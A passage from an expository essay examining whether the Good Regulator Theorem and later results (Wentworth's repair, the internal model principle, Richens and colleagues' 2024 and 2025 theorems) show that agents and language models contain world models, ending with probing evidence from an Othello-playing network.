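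This inequality is much closer to what a defender of the idealisation needs, because it covers imperfect regulators and is quantitative. The post suggests that mutual information is probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient. The inequality also doesn't usefully constrain a network that only predicts, since such a network removes no entropy from the text.

For predictors, the identity for the loss already provides an approximate guarantee. If the loss is close to H(Y|X), then D(p‖q) is small, so the network's probabilities must be close to the true ones on average. This guarantee follows from the definition of the loss, without a theorem about regulators, and it covers only the network's output probabilities. For Kimi-K2-Base, the estimated difference between the loss and H(Y|X) is 0.044 bits per byte. In the two-word language, the table of frequencies matches the true probabilities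 exactly.

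## Can the theorem be repaired so that it does force a model?

In the 1970 theorem, the regulator can see the system's state when it acts, so it doesn't have to remember anything. Wentworth's repair, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, removes this access. The regulator receives some data, can keep only a summary, and later learns what it needs the summary for. Under suitable conditions, the summary must match what the data reveal about the system.

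### A regulator that has to remember

In Wentworth's version, events happen in this order:

1. Data X arrive, carrying information about the state of a system, S.
2. The regulator stores a summary, M, and loses X itself.
3. A further input, Y, selects which "game" the regulator is playing, meaning how good each action would be in each state.
4. The regulator chooses its action, R, using only M and Y.
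5. R, S and Y together determine the outcome, Z.

The regulator now assigns a utility to each outcome and tries to maximize average utility, instead of minimizing H(Z). The data also need only yield a posterior, P(S|X), which gives the probability of each state given the data, and don't have to reveal the state completely.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
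- Information arrives in two stages, and the regulator has to hold on to what came first until it acts.
- Storage is costly, so M contains as little information as optimal play allows.
- The set of games is rich enough. Whenever two sets of data give different posteriors, there is at least one game in which the best actions differ.

Under these conditions, two sets of data, x and x′, leave the same memory exactly when they give the same posterior:

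M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S|x) = P(S|x′).

The proof looks at the regulator's whole strategy, which is the action it would take in each possible game. Given data x and game y, the best action r maximises

Σ P(s|x) U(r, s, y), summed over every state s,

where U(r, s, y) is the average utility of taking action r in state s in that game. The data enter this sum only through the posterior. If x and x′ give the same posterior, they pose the same problem in every game, and the same strategy is best for both. A memory that distinguished them would contain something the regulator doesn't need, which the condition on storage rules out. If the posteriors differ, the condition on games guarantees a game in which the regulator must act differently. By then it no longer has the data, so it can act differently only if its memories differ.

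Wentworth assumes for simplicity that only one strategy is optimal, but says the conclusion holds without this assumption. If strategies tie for optimal, the condition on games has to mean that no single action is best under both posteriors.

### Two bets on the weather

Suppose that on Monday a regulator sees one of four equally likely barometer readings, and that S is whether it rains on Tuesday. Overnight the regulator loses the reading and keeps only a label. On Tuesday morning somebody offers it one of two bets, with equal probability. The even bet pays 5 if it rains and costs 5 if it doesn't. The steep bet pays 3 if it rains and costs 7 if it doesn't. Refusing a bet earns nothing. The table gives the average result of accepting.

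| Reading | Chance of rain | Even bet | Steep bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 20% | −3 | −5 |
| b | 20% | −3 | −5 |
| c | 60% | +1 | −1 |
| d | 80% | +3 | +1 |

The best strategy is to refuse both bets after a or b, accept only the even bet after c, and accept either bet after d. The regulator therefore needs three labels, each corresponding to one posterior. The four readings carry two bits of information and the three labels carry 1.5, because a and b give the same probability of rain and so share a label.

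If the even bet were the only one on offer, readings c and d would call for the same action and one bit of memory would be enough. The condition on games would fail, and the memory would no longer match the posterior. The dial with a reset action fails the condition completely, since resetting is best whatever the posterior is, and a minimal memory stores nothing. So the repaired theorem doesn't apply to that regulator, which counts as a model under the 1970 theorem.

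The condition on games is that every difference between posteriors matters to some decision, and we conclude from it that the regulator must remember every difference. The proof isn't circular, because it infers something about the inside of the regulator from an assumption about the task. It can look circular because it depends so heavily on that assumption. The popular reading requires an inference of this kind, which the 1970 proof can't justify.

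The requirement of optimal decisions matters too. A regulator that used one label for a and b and another for c and d would need half a bit less storage, but its memory wouldn't record whether the chance of rain was 60% or 80%. It would still earn 0.5 per round on average, four-fifths of the 0.625 earned by the best possible regulator.

### What the memory contains

Wentworth describes M as "isomorphic" to the posterior and writes that it must store exactly the posterior. A commenter who had worked on related mathematics objected that many different systems can lead to the same optimal M, so M alone can't contain the whole posterior.

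In the weather example, for instance, suppose the chances of rain were 10%, 10%, 55% and 90% instead. The best strategy and the three labels would not change, so nobody could tell from the label for reading c whether the chance was 60% or 55%. The commenter added that one can recover the posterior, up to technicalities, from M together with the regulator's strategy. With only two bets, the strategy shows that the chance after c is between 50% and 70%, and more varied bets would narrow that range. It is therefore fairer to say that the regulator as a whole encodes the posterior, and that the memory only distinguishes different posteriors.

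Even so, M is much closer than Conant and Ashby's mapping to what people usually mean by a model. It lies between input and output, it carries information about the system, and the regulator uses it. If S is a future state, like Tuesday's weather, M also distinguishes between forecasts. But Wentworth's theorem doesn't require M to be organised like the system. The three labels have no parts that correspond to clouds or air pressure, and the regulator could assign them by consulting a printed card. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model requires a simple function from internal activity to a description of the world, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

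Wentworth seems to have seen this limit. In the comments, Wentworth called the theorem a side project and described the more promising question of when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its system, not just its input-output behaviour.

### How the repair reached neural networks

Wentworth posted the theorem on 9 February 2021. Eight days later, Rohin Shah applied it to neural networks in a summary for issue 138 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. In his version, X is the training data, M is the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the later input is a new image to classify. If the image weren't new, the weights could just contain ready-made answers. Shah concluded that one can regard a trained network's weights as a model of the world, since the data that shaped them came from the world.

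In a review posted under *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a reader goes further and says that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks in the real world will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. The reviewer marvels that this can be proved, at least under plausible conditions, but admits to lacking the mathematics to evaluate the theorem and invites objections. The review doesn't include the "careful setup to make the causal structure match" that Wentworth had said any particular network would need. Wentworth expected that this setup could be done for most designs in practical use, but did not do it.

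Thane Ruthenis's post *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that if researchers could fully read and edit an AI system's world model, they could make the system safe. This plan requires the system to have a world model. Ruthenis calls the existence of one intuitively obvious and offers Wentworth's theorem as a proof, again treating the weights as M. In one example, a network learning to drive can discard whatever its training data contain about planes overhead, because planes make no difference to driving, but it should keep information about heavy clouds, which often mean rain and poor visibility.

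This example uses the theorem well, because it allows for a memory that contains only what the decisions require. But Ruthenis also wants the world model to be a single module that researchers can find, and admits that the evidence for this is mixed. Researchers had used a technique called ROME to alter facts stored in a language model, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, which they changed to Rome. When asked about the tower, the edited model answered as though it were in Rome, but when asked about Rome, it didn't mention the tower. Perhaps the model had no unified store of facts about Rome, or perhaps the edit changed only one route to a store that did exist. Wentworth's theorem can't help decide between these explanations, because it applies whether the memory is in one place or scattered.

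### The four conditions in a language model

The requirement for two stages fits training well. A language model no longer has its training text when a user's prompt arrives, so anything it uses from that text must be in the weights, unless it can look things up with a search tool. The requirement fits a single conversation much less well. Most language models are transformers, a type of network that keeps the results of its processing for every earlier token in its context and can use them when predicting the next token. A transformer therefore doesn't have to compress the conversation into one small summary.

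Training does not meet the condition on storage. A network is too small to keep all its training text, but ordinary training puts little pressure on it to discard details that it has room for, and language models can recite some passages word for word. Without this condition, different posteriors still require different memories, but the memory may also contain any amount of other material. A complete archive of the training text would then meet the theorem's remaining requirement, although people contrast that sort of memory with a world model.

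Language models don't make optimal decisions either, though their predictions are fairly close to the best possible. The weather example shows that a small loss in performance can accompany a large gap in the memory, because losing a distinction that seldom affects the score lowers the score only slightly.

Whether the games are rich enough depends on what S is. Wentworth suggested in the comments that S should be the thing the network has to predict. If that is the next token after a prompt, the condition holds easily, because the best action under the usual score is to report the token's true probabilities, and any change in those probabilities changes the best action. But the posterior is then about text. If S is the state of the world that the text describes, the condition holds only for differences that would affect the best predictions after some prompt. For example, weather reports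 and slips of paper drawn from two bags could produce the same two-word sentences, and no prompt in that language would distinguish them. Real text reflects far more of the world than this, so a network would benefit from retaining a great deal about the world, but how much depends on the text and can't be determined from the theorem.

Treating the weights as M also raises a problem that none of these applications discusses. The theorem compares the memories that different data would have produced, but a given language model has only one training set and one set of weights. If its conditions hold, the theorem shows that a training set with different implications would have led to different weights, which hardly anyone doubts. It doesn't follow that the actual weights contain anything recognisable as a map of Manhattan.

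Wentworth's repaired theorem reaches a conclusion about the inside of a regulator, and it covers regulators with incomplete information. It is narrower than the 1970 title, which refers to every good regulator, because it applies only to optimal regulators that store as little as possible and face a suitably varied set of tasks.

### Controllers that run on their own

Control engineers have their own theorem about internal models, Francis and Wonham's internal model principle. Its classical form concerns a controller that must hold an error at zero despite disturbances of a particular type, such as constants or regular oscillations. If the system is linear and the control must keep working when the system's properties change slightly, the controller has to contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. Ruffini describes the principle as the rigorous result that replaces the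 good regulator theorem in modern control theory.

A heated room shows why a controller might need such a copy. Suppose that without heating the room settles d degrees below its target, and that each unit of heating, u, raises it by one degree. The error is then

e = d − u.

A controller could set its heating in proportion to the error, say u = 3e. The room would settle with an error of d/4, so if d is 4 it would stay one degree too cold. The error can't reach zero, because the heating would then stop. Another controller might adjust its heating at each step by half of the current error:

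u(t + 1) = u(t) + ½e(t).

The controller's heating rises from 0 to 2, 3, 3.5 and on towards 4. Once the error is zero, the controller keeps supplying 4 units because it has stored that number. Engineers call the part that stores it an integrator. When there is no error, the integrator's value stays constant, as the disturbance does, and in this sense it is a model of a constant disturbance. To cancel a regular oscillation perfectly, a controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency.

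By this standard, the precision temperature controller that Kennaway gave as an example of control without a model does contain one. It uses PID control, which includes an integrator that accumulates past error. An ordinary on/off thermostat has no integrator and, as Ruffini points out, cycles around the target temperature instead of holding it exactly. The PID controller's model is very narrow. It represents only the disturbance, and the principle doesn't require the controller to represent the room, the heater or anything else it acts on.

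Thobani examines a later and more general version by Wonham, which doesn't need linear equations. It has four assumptions:

1. The state of the disturbance's source determines the states of the controller and of the thing it controls.
2. While control is perfect, one could in principle work out the source's starting state from the controller's sequence of states.
3. Control is perfect, at least in the long run.
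4. While control is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its present one.

It follows that the controller eventually runs on its own, and that each state of the source corresponds to a different state of the controller. If two states of the source corresponded to the same state of the controller, the controller would go through the same sequence in both cases. Nobody could then tell from that sequence where the source had started, which contradicts the second assumption. Thobani notes that the theorem proves only this one-to-one match, since the assumptions already contain the controller's independence.

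Thobani's bicycle meets every one of these assumptions. The source is the ground under the front wheel, which Thobani describes by its height and its next change in height. The controller is the suspension spring, and control is perfect when the bicycle is level. The change in height halves at each step until it is smaller than 0.1, after which the ground is flat. The spring therefore qualifies as an internal model, yet it carries information about the ground only while the ground is pressing on it. If someone lifted the bicycle off the ground, the spring could not represent the terrain.

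One might reply by requiring that the source have no effect on the controller while control is perfect. Thobani answers with a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. No later wave affects the rock. Thobani supposes that the rock also contains a clock, such as a reliable pattern of radiation. Its location records the first wave and its clock records the time, and together they determine the height of every later wave. We can then sort the rock's states into two groups:

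- high wave: on the beach at an even time, or on the seabed at an odd time
- low wave: on the beach at an odd time, or on the seabed at an even time

The groups alternate exactly as the waves do, so the rock satisfies even the strengthened criteria.

The rock example is less decisive than it may appear. If a person could read the clock as a count, they could use the rock to predict the waves just by checking whether the number was odd or even. Thobani replies that the clock's infinitely many states may have no such readable pattern, in which case decoding them would take an infinite list. A stronger objection to calling the rock a model is that nothing in it uses the match between its states and the waves. For Thobani, a genuine model has to supply predictions that guide what some agent does.

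Unlike the 1970 theorem, the internal model principle requires the controller to have an internal state that varies with the source. But it covers only perfect control, which makes it hard to apply to language models. Natural text is partly unpredictable, so a next-token predictor's errors never settle at zero.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues need almost no conditions, because they change what it means to have a model. Their agent has an internal state that determines its action. The environment responds by moving to a new state and producing a sensor reading, which updates the agent's state. An observer chooses a "good set" of combinations of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

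The thermostat in Virgo and colleagues' example should keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. Suppose that at each step the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat switches off when it reads 24 or more and on when it reads 20 or less. Once the cycle is under way, the temperature is always between 20 and 23 when the thermostat is in its "on" state and between 21 and 24 when it is in its "off" state. On their account, an observer could treat these ranges as what the thermostat believes in each state.

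For this to be a reasonable interpretation, the beliefs must change as a reasoner's would. The agent may forget information, as long as its new belief doesn't exclude anything that is still possible. Suppose the thermostat is on and reads 22. A perfect reasoner would conclude that the temperature is exactly 22, but the thermostat stays on, so its attributed belief is still only that the temperature is between 20 and 23. According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update consistently in this way and always imply that its goal is met. The proof mostly translates between the two descriptions, since each belief is the list of environment states that can accompany a given agent state.

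This covers agents with limited senses and agents that regulate their own bodies, and it doesn't require them to be as simple as possible. It also covers a doorstop, which has only one state, so its attributed belief never changes, however complicated its surroundings are. At the other extreme, the beliefs attributed to a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects would follow what the detective learns. Virgo and colleagues accept both cases and say the models can be more or less trivial. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

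Unlike the 1970 theorem, the result applies to every good regulator, but having a model no longer implies having a distinct part that does the modelling. The definition of regulation is also strict, because the agent must stay within the good set indefinitely. A coding agent that fails at one job in fifty is not a good regulator unless the observer chooses a good set that allows for the failures. The result also assumes a world without chance, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to a random one is not straightforward.

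### Counting shared information

Ruffini replaces entropy with algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A regulator is good if the record of the outcome is simpler with the regulator switched on than with it off. Δ is the difference in complexity, measured in bits. The regulator "contains a model" if knowing its program would shorten the shortest description of the world's program. The main theorem sets an upper limit on the probability of any pairing of world and regulator, given the observed record, and this limit halves for each bit by which their shared information falls short of Δ. Ruffini concludes that a large and persistent Δ makes it very unlikely that the regulator shares little information with its world.

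This is much more general, because it needs no linear equations, perfect control or assumed statistics, and it applies to a single run. However, the probabilities come from a prior that favours short programs, and they can be badly wrong about a case we understand. Suppose someone turns the dial 1,000 times at random and a regulator resets it each time. With the regulator off, the record of positions takes about 1,500 bits to describe. With it on, the record is a row of zeros, so Δ is close to 1,500. The regulator's program is only "reset", so it contains very little information and can't share more than that with the world. Ruffini's limit therefore makes this pairing extremely improbable, even though anyone could build it. Nobody can compute algorithmic complexity exactly either, so in practice one has to estimate Δ with file-compression software.

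Touchette and Lloyd's inequality avoids this mistake because it accounts for what a blind regulator could achieve. A December 2025 post about the result compares ear plugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Ear plugs block sound without registering what it is. The headphones measure the incoming sound and produce its inverse, so their output carries information about it. The inequality provides a guarantee for imperfect regulators, but it doesn't establish Wentworth's conclusion about memory. It measures the information in a regulator's action, and a circuit that inverts each sound as it arrives can provide that information without storing anything for later.

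## Do newer theorems prove what the old one was thought to prove?

Newer theorems prove part of what the Good Regulator Theorem was thought to prove. Richens and colleagues showed in 2025 that if an agent does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, we can work out how its environment behaves from the agent's choices alone. Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this result is about prediction. But it applies only to agents that succeed at a demanding set of goals, so it doesn't show that every capable system has a world model.

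### Goals with many steps

The environment in the 2025 theorem has a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the whole current state and chooses an action. The next state depends only on these two things and on chance:

P(s′ | s, a) = the probability that s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s.

The transition probabilities never change, and some series of actions can lead from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with limited error.

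The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine, which takes a series of steps that must all work, or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

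The agent follows a fixed rule that gives one action for each goal and history. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent repairs the machine or finds the engineer 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 54% of the time.

### Reading probabilities from choices

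Suppose that when a dial is at 0, pulling a lever moves the dial to 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves it at 0. We don't know this probability, but we can set the agent goals. We tell it to press a green or a red button, then pull the lever ten times, always with the dial starting at 0. If it pressed green, it succeeds if at most k pulls move the dial. If it pressed red, it succeeds if more than k do.

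| k | Chance that at most k pulls work (green) | Chance that more than k work (red) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

The best agent presses red when k is 1 or 2 and green when k is 3 or more. We can find where it switches by asking for its first action at each value of k, without watching it pull the lever. A switch at 3 out of 10 suggests a probability of about 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely option if it is at least half as likely as the other, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4. We could still infer from its choices that the probability is around 0.2 to 0.4.

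The agent has to press a button before it first pulls the lever, so it can't rely on feedback as a thermostat does.

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where P is the true probability. Each trial adds two sub-goals, one for getting into position and acting and one for the result, and the opening action adds one more. Five trials therefore need a depth of 11. For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is then at most √(0.5/9), or about 0.24. At a depth of 101, which allows fifty trials, it is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075.

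Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 has the same limit of 0.075 if the guarantee extends to a depth of 901. The bound is weak for rare events, however. If P is 0.001, the limit at a depth of 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times P.

The agent in this proof doesn't have to be good at every goal of depth n, only at a small set for each transition, but few people would think of giving an agent such goals. With ten pulls, the either-or goal covers 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) showed that simpler goals are enough. Each offers a choice between two sequences, such as three successes in a row or five failures in a row.

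### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure, also based on runs of successes and failures, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained ten agents on each amount of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in these estimates was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most.

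At every level of training, the agents failed completely at some goals that the best possible agent could achieve. Their δ was therefore 1, which makes the denominator of the bound zero, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model, apparently because the better-trained agents did well on average.

This is less surprising given that each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used the estimates to plan. The procedure recovered that model from the agents' choices alone, but the experiment doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one.

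Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own estimates. Ten thousand random steps provide about 100 trials for each of the 100 combinations of state and action. If a result has a probability of 0.2, its frequency in 100 trials will differ from 0.2 by about 0.03 on average. With the most training and the deepest goals, the average error in the recovered model was 0.031.

### Agents with immediate goals

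Suppose a robot must open a door on its next step, and can either push or pull. If pushing works 90% of the time and pulling 20%, the robot should push. It should also push if the figures are 2% and 1%. We can infer from its choice which action is better, but very little about how likely either is to work.

The paper's second theorem generalises this. Even if an agent chooses optimally for every goal that it must achieve at the next step, its choices place no limit on any single transition probability. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. The argument also works without exact ties, because adding a tiny fraction of the real environment's differences between actions makes the real agent's choices the best ones again and leaves the probabilities almost unrestricted.

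Next-token prediction is also about the next step, but it doesn't follow that language models need not model anything. The agent in this theorem reveals only which action it prefers, whereas a language model gives a probability for every token. If the robot had to state the chance that pushing would work, and were penalized for inaccuracy, it would need to distinguish 90% from 2%. Similarly, a predictor with nearly minimal loss must give nearly the right probabilities for the next token.

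If we treat the text so far as the state, those are the transition probabilities of text. Multiplying them gives the probability of any longer passage:

P(w₁, w₂ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁).

A good next-token predictor therefore has a predictive model of text, though this alone doesn't show that it has a model of the world the text describes. The theorem shows only that an agent with immediate goals, such as the robot at the door, doesn't need to know the probabilities, though it may still know them.

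### When the environment changes

A year earlier, Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that cope with changes to their environment. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to find out how to adjust. If an agent makes nearly optimal decisions after each of a large enough set of such changes, we can work out an approximate causal model from those decisions. The model shows which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities, for everything that influences how well the agent does.

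We again look for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that getting wet is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella, so that an umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 20%. We tell the agent that a machine will leave the weather alone on a randomly chosen fraction q of days and prevent rain on the rest. The chance of rain is now q times the usual chance. If the agent starts to carry an umbrella when q rises above 0.5, the usual chance must be 0.2/0.5, or 40%.

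The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, which leaves out those where effects happen to cancel exactly. It also assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment, as when a program labels photographs. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this second assumption.

The post *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that the agent is given a description of each change, whereas real agents detect changes with their senses. Richens and Everitt had argued that the description only makes the agent's task easier. An agent that copes without the description could also cope when given one, by ignoring it, so the agent must have the same knowledge. Their argument is correct, but an agent that can't detect a change will often respond badly to it, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

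Richens and colleagues point out that coping with changes to an environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. For example, an agent in an unchanged world may only need to know that air pressure and a barometer's needle move together. If somebody holds the needle still, the agent has to know that the pressure moves the needle and not the other way round.

### Chance, hidden states and memory

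The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent makes no random choices. Without this restriction, an agent could toss a coin to choose between the green and red buttons and then pull the lever as instructed. It would succeed half the time whatever the lever's probability is. Its failure rate would be at most 0.5, because no agent can succeed more than twice as often, but its choices would reveal nothing about the lever's probability. Cifuentes proves a version for agents that make random choices, but it requires δ to be below 0.5. At a depth of 101, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

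Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state, and even to agents that see the same thing everywhere. Such an agent still has to know its environment because the goals refer to the real states and there is no time limit. After the first choice, it can succeed by moving at random, perhaps without ever finding out that it has succeeded, so it only needs to know which of the two results is more likely. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might not need to know the real transition probabilities.

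Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, limits the agent's average failure rate instead of its failure rate on every goal. This is closer to how people test real systems, and it covers agents like those in the experiment, which failed completely at some goals. But the conclusion is weaker. The limit on the average error in the recovered model shrinks as the goals get deeper, but never below a level that depends on the average failure rate. If that rate is 0.1, the limit never falls below 0.1. This is reasonable, because an agent could fail a tenth of its goals by being badly wrong about a tenth of the transitions.

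When part of the state is hidden, Nayebi no longer tries to recover the real transition probabilities. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so the agent may not need to tell them apart to succeed. But its memory must still distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions on the tests it faces. Nayebi remarks that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Wentworth's repaired theorem has the same limitation, which is why it needs a sufficiently varied set of games.

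*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) is also about memory. Suppose an agent works in two buildings with identical junctions, and the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. Nobody tells the agent which building it is in, so it must remember something from earlier that distinguishes them. Suppose also that a wrong turn loses the agent one point, that there is no discount for delay, and that the agent always reaches the junction and scores within 0.1 of the best possible in both buildings. The paper's theorem then implies that the contents of the agent's memory at the junction must differ between the buildings by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap.

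That could be a single bit, which is far less than a map of either building. Yamin and colleagues show in a second theorem that one can decode approximate transition probabilities from the agent's memory, but only if the memory already contains enough information to evaluate a set of specially designed goals. The values of those goals are themselves predictions about the next state, so the condition already assumes much of what the theorem concludes.

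### Information in the policy

The 2025 theorem sets no conditions on how the agent works inside. The agent could be a huge printed book that lists the best first action for every goal and every history. For each version of the lever test, the book contains only the word "green" or "red". We could still recover the lever's probability from these entries, so the book contains a world model in the theorem's sense, even though nothing in it calculates what would happen if someone pulled the lever.

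Richens and colleagues write that their proof shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. The conference paper by Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) is titled *General agents need world models*, and a later version replaces "need" with "contain". A reader could easily take "contain" to mean that the agent has a distinct part that does the modelling, which the proof doesn't show.

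The post about the 2024 theorem similarly criticizes the term "world model" for implying a part of the mind that the agent consults. Reconstructing a causal model from an agent's decisions doesn't show that the agent has such a part, just as assigning a utility function to a consistent gambler doesn't show that the gambler has ever calculated one.

A defender can reply that information in an agent's actions must come from somewhere inside the agent, a point made in an online explainer about another 2026 result. This is true even of the book, where the information is in the printed words. The reply supports the claim that a sufficiently general agent has information about its environment, which is more than the 1970 theorem can show, but it leaves open how the agent stores or uses that information.

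How much information an agent must have about its environment depends heavily on its goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), which the explainer describes, considers an agent with a single goal, to collect as much reward as possible. If we know nothing about the environment at first, learning the best policy gives us n log₂ m bits about it, where n here is the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. The full set of transition probabilities for an environment of this size contains 1,900 independent numbers, so most of the environment remains unknown. We can learn much more from the agent in the 2025 theorem because it has many goals.

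The assumptions about the environment are hard to meet outside simple simulations. Language-model agents rarely see the whole state, and an agent that has sent an email can't return to the state it was in before sending it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only fully observed environments and say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables.

### Three theorems in one citation

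The assumptions and conclusions of the 1970, 2024 and 2025 theorems differ in almost every respect.

| | 1970 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | one, in one environment | one, in many altered environments | many, in one environment |
| Success | the least possible H(Z) | high average utility | a high chance of reaching each goal |
| Standard required | optimal, with no leftover randomness | close to optimal after every change | at most a fraction δ worse than the best agent |
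| What the agent observes | the whole state | some variables, and which change has occurred | the whole state and its history |
| Do actions affect later states? | the theorem covers only one round | no | yes |
| Conclusion | the action is a function of the state | one can recover a causal model from the decisions | one can recover transition probabilities from the choices |

Writers nevertheless cite the old and new theorems together, as Tehenan and colleagues did with those of 1970 and 2024. Yamin and colleagues present the good regulator theorem as the classical statement in a line of work on why agents need world models, and the 2024 and 2025 theorems as developments of it. Richens and Everitt suggest that their result can be read as a more precise, causal good regulator theorem, though they also say that the original could be trivial.

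This is fair as history, because all three papers are about what a successful agent must have in common with its environment. But it is misleading as a summary of what mathematicians have proved, because it suggests that three theorems support one conclusion. The newer proofs don't use the old theorem, and their results don't follow from it.

Citing the old and new theorems together also leaves out the conditions of the newer ones, which apply to agents that succeed at many goals or in many altered environments. Someone who reads only that "regulation requires a model" would apply the newer theorems to a thermostat, which has one goal and would fail every test in the 2025 proof. A reader might also mistakenly think that Conant and Ashby showed that regulators can predict.

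The 2025 paper counts against the popular reading even in the case that Conant and Ashby studied. Their regulator sees a state, acts once and gets an outcome, much like an agent whose goals are all immediate. The second theorem shows that such an agent can be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities. Nayebi also makes this connection, calling single-trial goals the classic pitfall behind the good regulator theorem because a constant policy may be good enough for them.

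## If the theorem does not settle it, what evidence does?

Language models may have world models even though Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't show that they do, just as 97 is prime even if someone gives a bad argument for it. Researchers look for evidence by reading and altering a network's internal activity, or by checking whether its outputs are consistent with a single world.

### A definition that experiments can test

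Li and colleagues' definition of a world model can be written as an equation. Suppose the world is in state w, and the network receives data α(w) about it, such as a camera image. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into internal activity, and the rest turns that activity into an output. The activity contains a world model if there is a readout g such that

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every state w,

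where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world, like the robot vacuum cleaner's location on a floor plan. In practice the two sides only have to match approximately. Both g and φ must be simple, which for φ usually means that a person could readily understand it. Without this restriction we could choose any readout at all and call whatever it produced a description of the world.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute the same description directly from the input. It is "emergent" only if no equally simple function could compute it from the output, since a network trained to report something will represent it just before doing so. It is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output, so that editing it has predictable effects.

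In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote positive text when the researchers fixed that neuron at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero.

The "learned" condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain rough geographical information. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that they could read geographical facts from a language model's activity with a linear function, but Li and colleagues say that showing the model learned this representation would take more work.

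These conditions require much more than a mapping from states to outputs. The dial regulator that follows R = −S mod 3 satisfies the 1970 theorem, but it receives S as its input, so any representation of S inside it fails the "learned" condition. The regulator that always resets the dial fails the "causal" condition because its output never varies.

### A network that plays Othello

The best-known evidence comes from a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move can turn over many of the opponent's discs. In 2022 Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and three colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 20 million game transcripts, each a list of moves such as D3 and E3. As *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) explains, nobody gave the network the rules or told it there was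 a board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

The researchers then trained probes, which are simple functions that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes could recover the contents of the board. Later work by Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that linear probes were enough if each disc was labelled as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white. The original researchers also edited the activity to alter the board it represented, and the network's predictions changed. This worked even for some boards that could not arise in an ordinary game.

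The Othello network is a good candidate for meeting all the conditions. Because discs keep changing colour, there is no simple way to read the position from a list of moves or a list of legal next moves. But Li and colleagues add that later studies found the network also relying on brittle rules of thumb, so the world model explains only part of what the network does.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, concluded from this work in 2023 that "LLMs build world models". *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the edits show a learned representation of the board that plays a role in prediction, but not that this amounts to understanding in any wider sense. The Othello experiment also shows only that next-token training can produce a world model when the world is tiny and the transcripts completely determine its state. Human writing describes a vastly larger world, partially and sometimes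 wrongly.

### Spatial words in Llama 3.2

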